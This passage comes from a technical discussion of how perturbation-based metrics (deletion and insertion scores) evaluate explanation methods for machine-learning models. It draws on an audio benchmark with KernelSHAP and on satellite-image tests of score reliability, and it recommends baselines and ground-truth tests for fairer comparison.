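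The order of the masks can also favour a method. For the bird that needs all eight segments, the deletion score is the average output over 73 steps as segments are hidden, from none to all 72. The insertion score is the same average as segments are shown. A lower deletion score and a higher insertion score are better.

| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| All eight bird segments first | 0.01 | 0.89 |
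| One bird segment first, the rest in random order | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Random order | 0.11 | 0.11 |

A ranking that finds only one of the eight segments gets a perfect deletion score, because hiding that segment alone reduces the output to zero. If any one bird segment were enough to produce the output, insertion would have this weakness instead, and deletion would distinguish complete rankings from partial ones. A method that searches for the segment whose removal lowers the output most will therefore do well on deletion, and one that builds up a sufficient set will do well on insertion, whether or not they find the whole pattern.

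The audio benchmark shows that such scores can rank a method very differently from a comparison with a known answer. Bolaños and colleagues measured how much the model's score fell when they hid the most important 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of segments. KernelSHAP was the best method for the drum recordings by this measure, but the worst when judged against the known times of the drum hits. They also cite earlier findings that such measures can give high scores to explanations that highlight suppressor variables. This would happen in the glare example because hiding the background changes the output so much.

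Klotz and colleagues tested whether changing the deletion procedure makes it more dependable. They rated each version on whether its scores stayed steady under small disturbances and changed under large ones, with 1 as the ideal. They note that a dependable score may still measure the wrong thing. On satellite images, hiding the most important segments first had a rating of 0.58 with random values as the fill, 0.61 with black and 0.64 with the mean value. Hiding the least important segments first, with the mean value, had a rating of 0.75. This order keeps the essential parts visible for longer, which helps when a large field or forest contains the same evidence many times.

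A comparison is fairer if it replaces masked inputs with different values from those used to produce the explanation, reports both deletion and insertion scores, and includes random rankings as a baseline. Tests with planted patterns or known event times are stronger still, because the right answer doesn't depend on the altered inputs used to produce the explanation.
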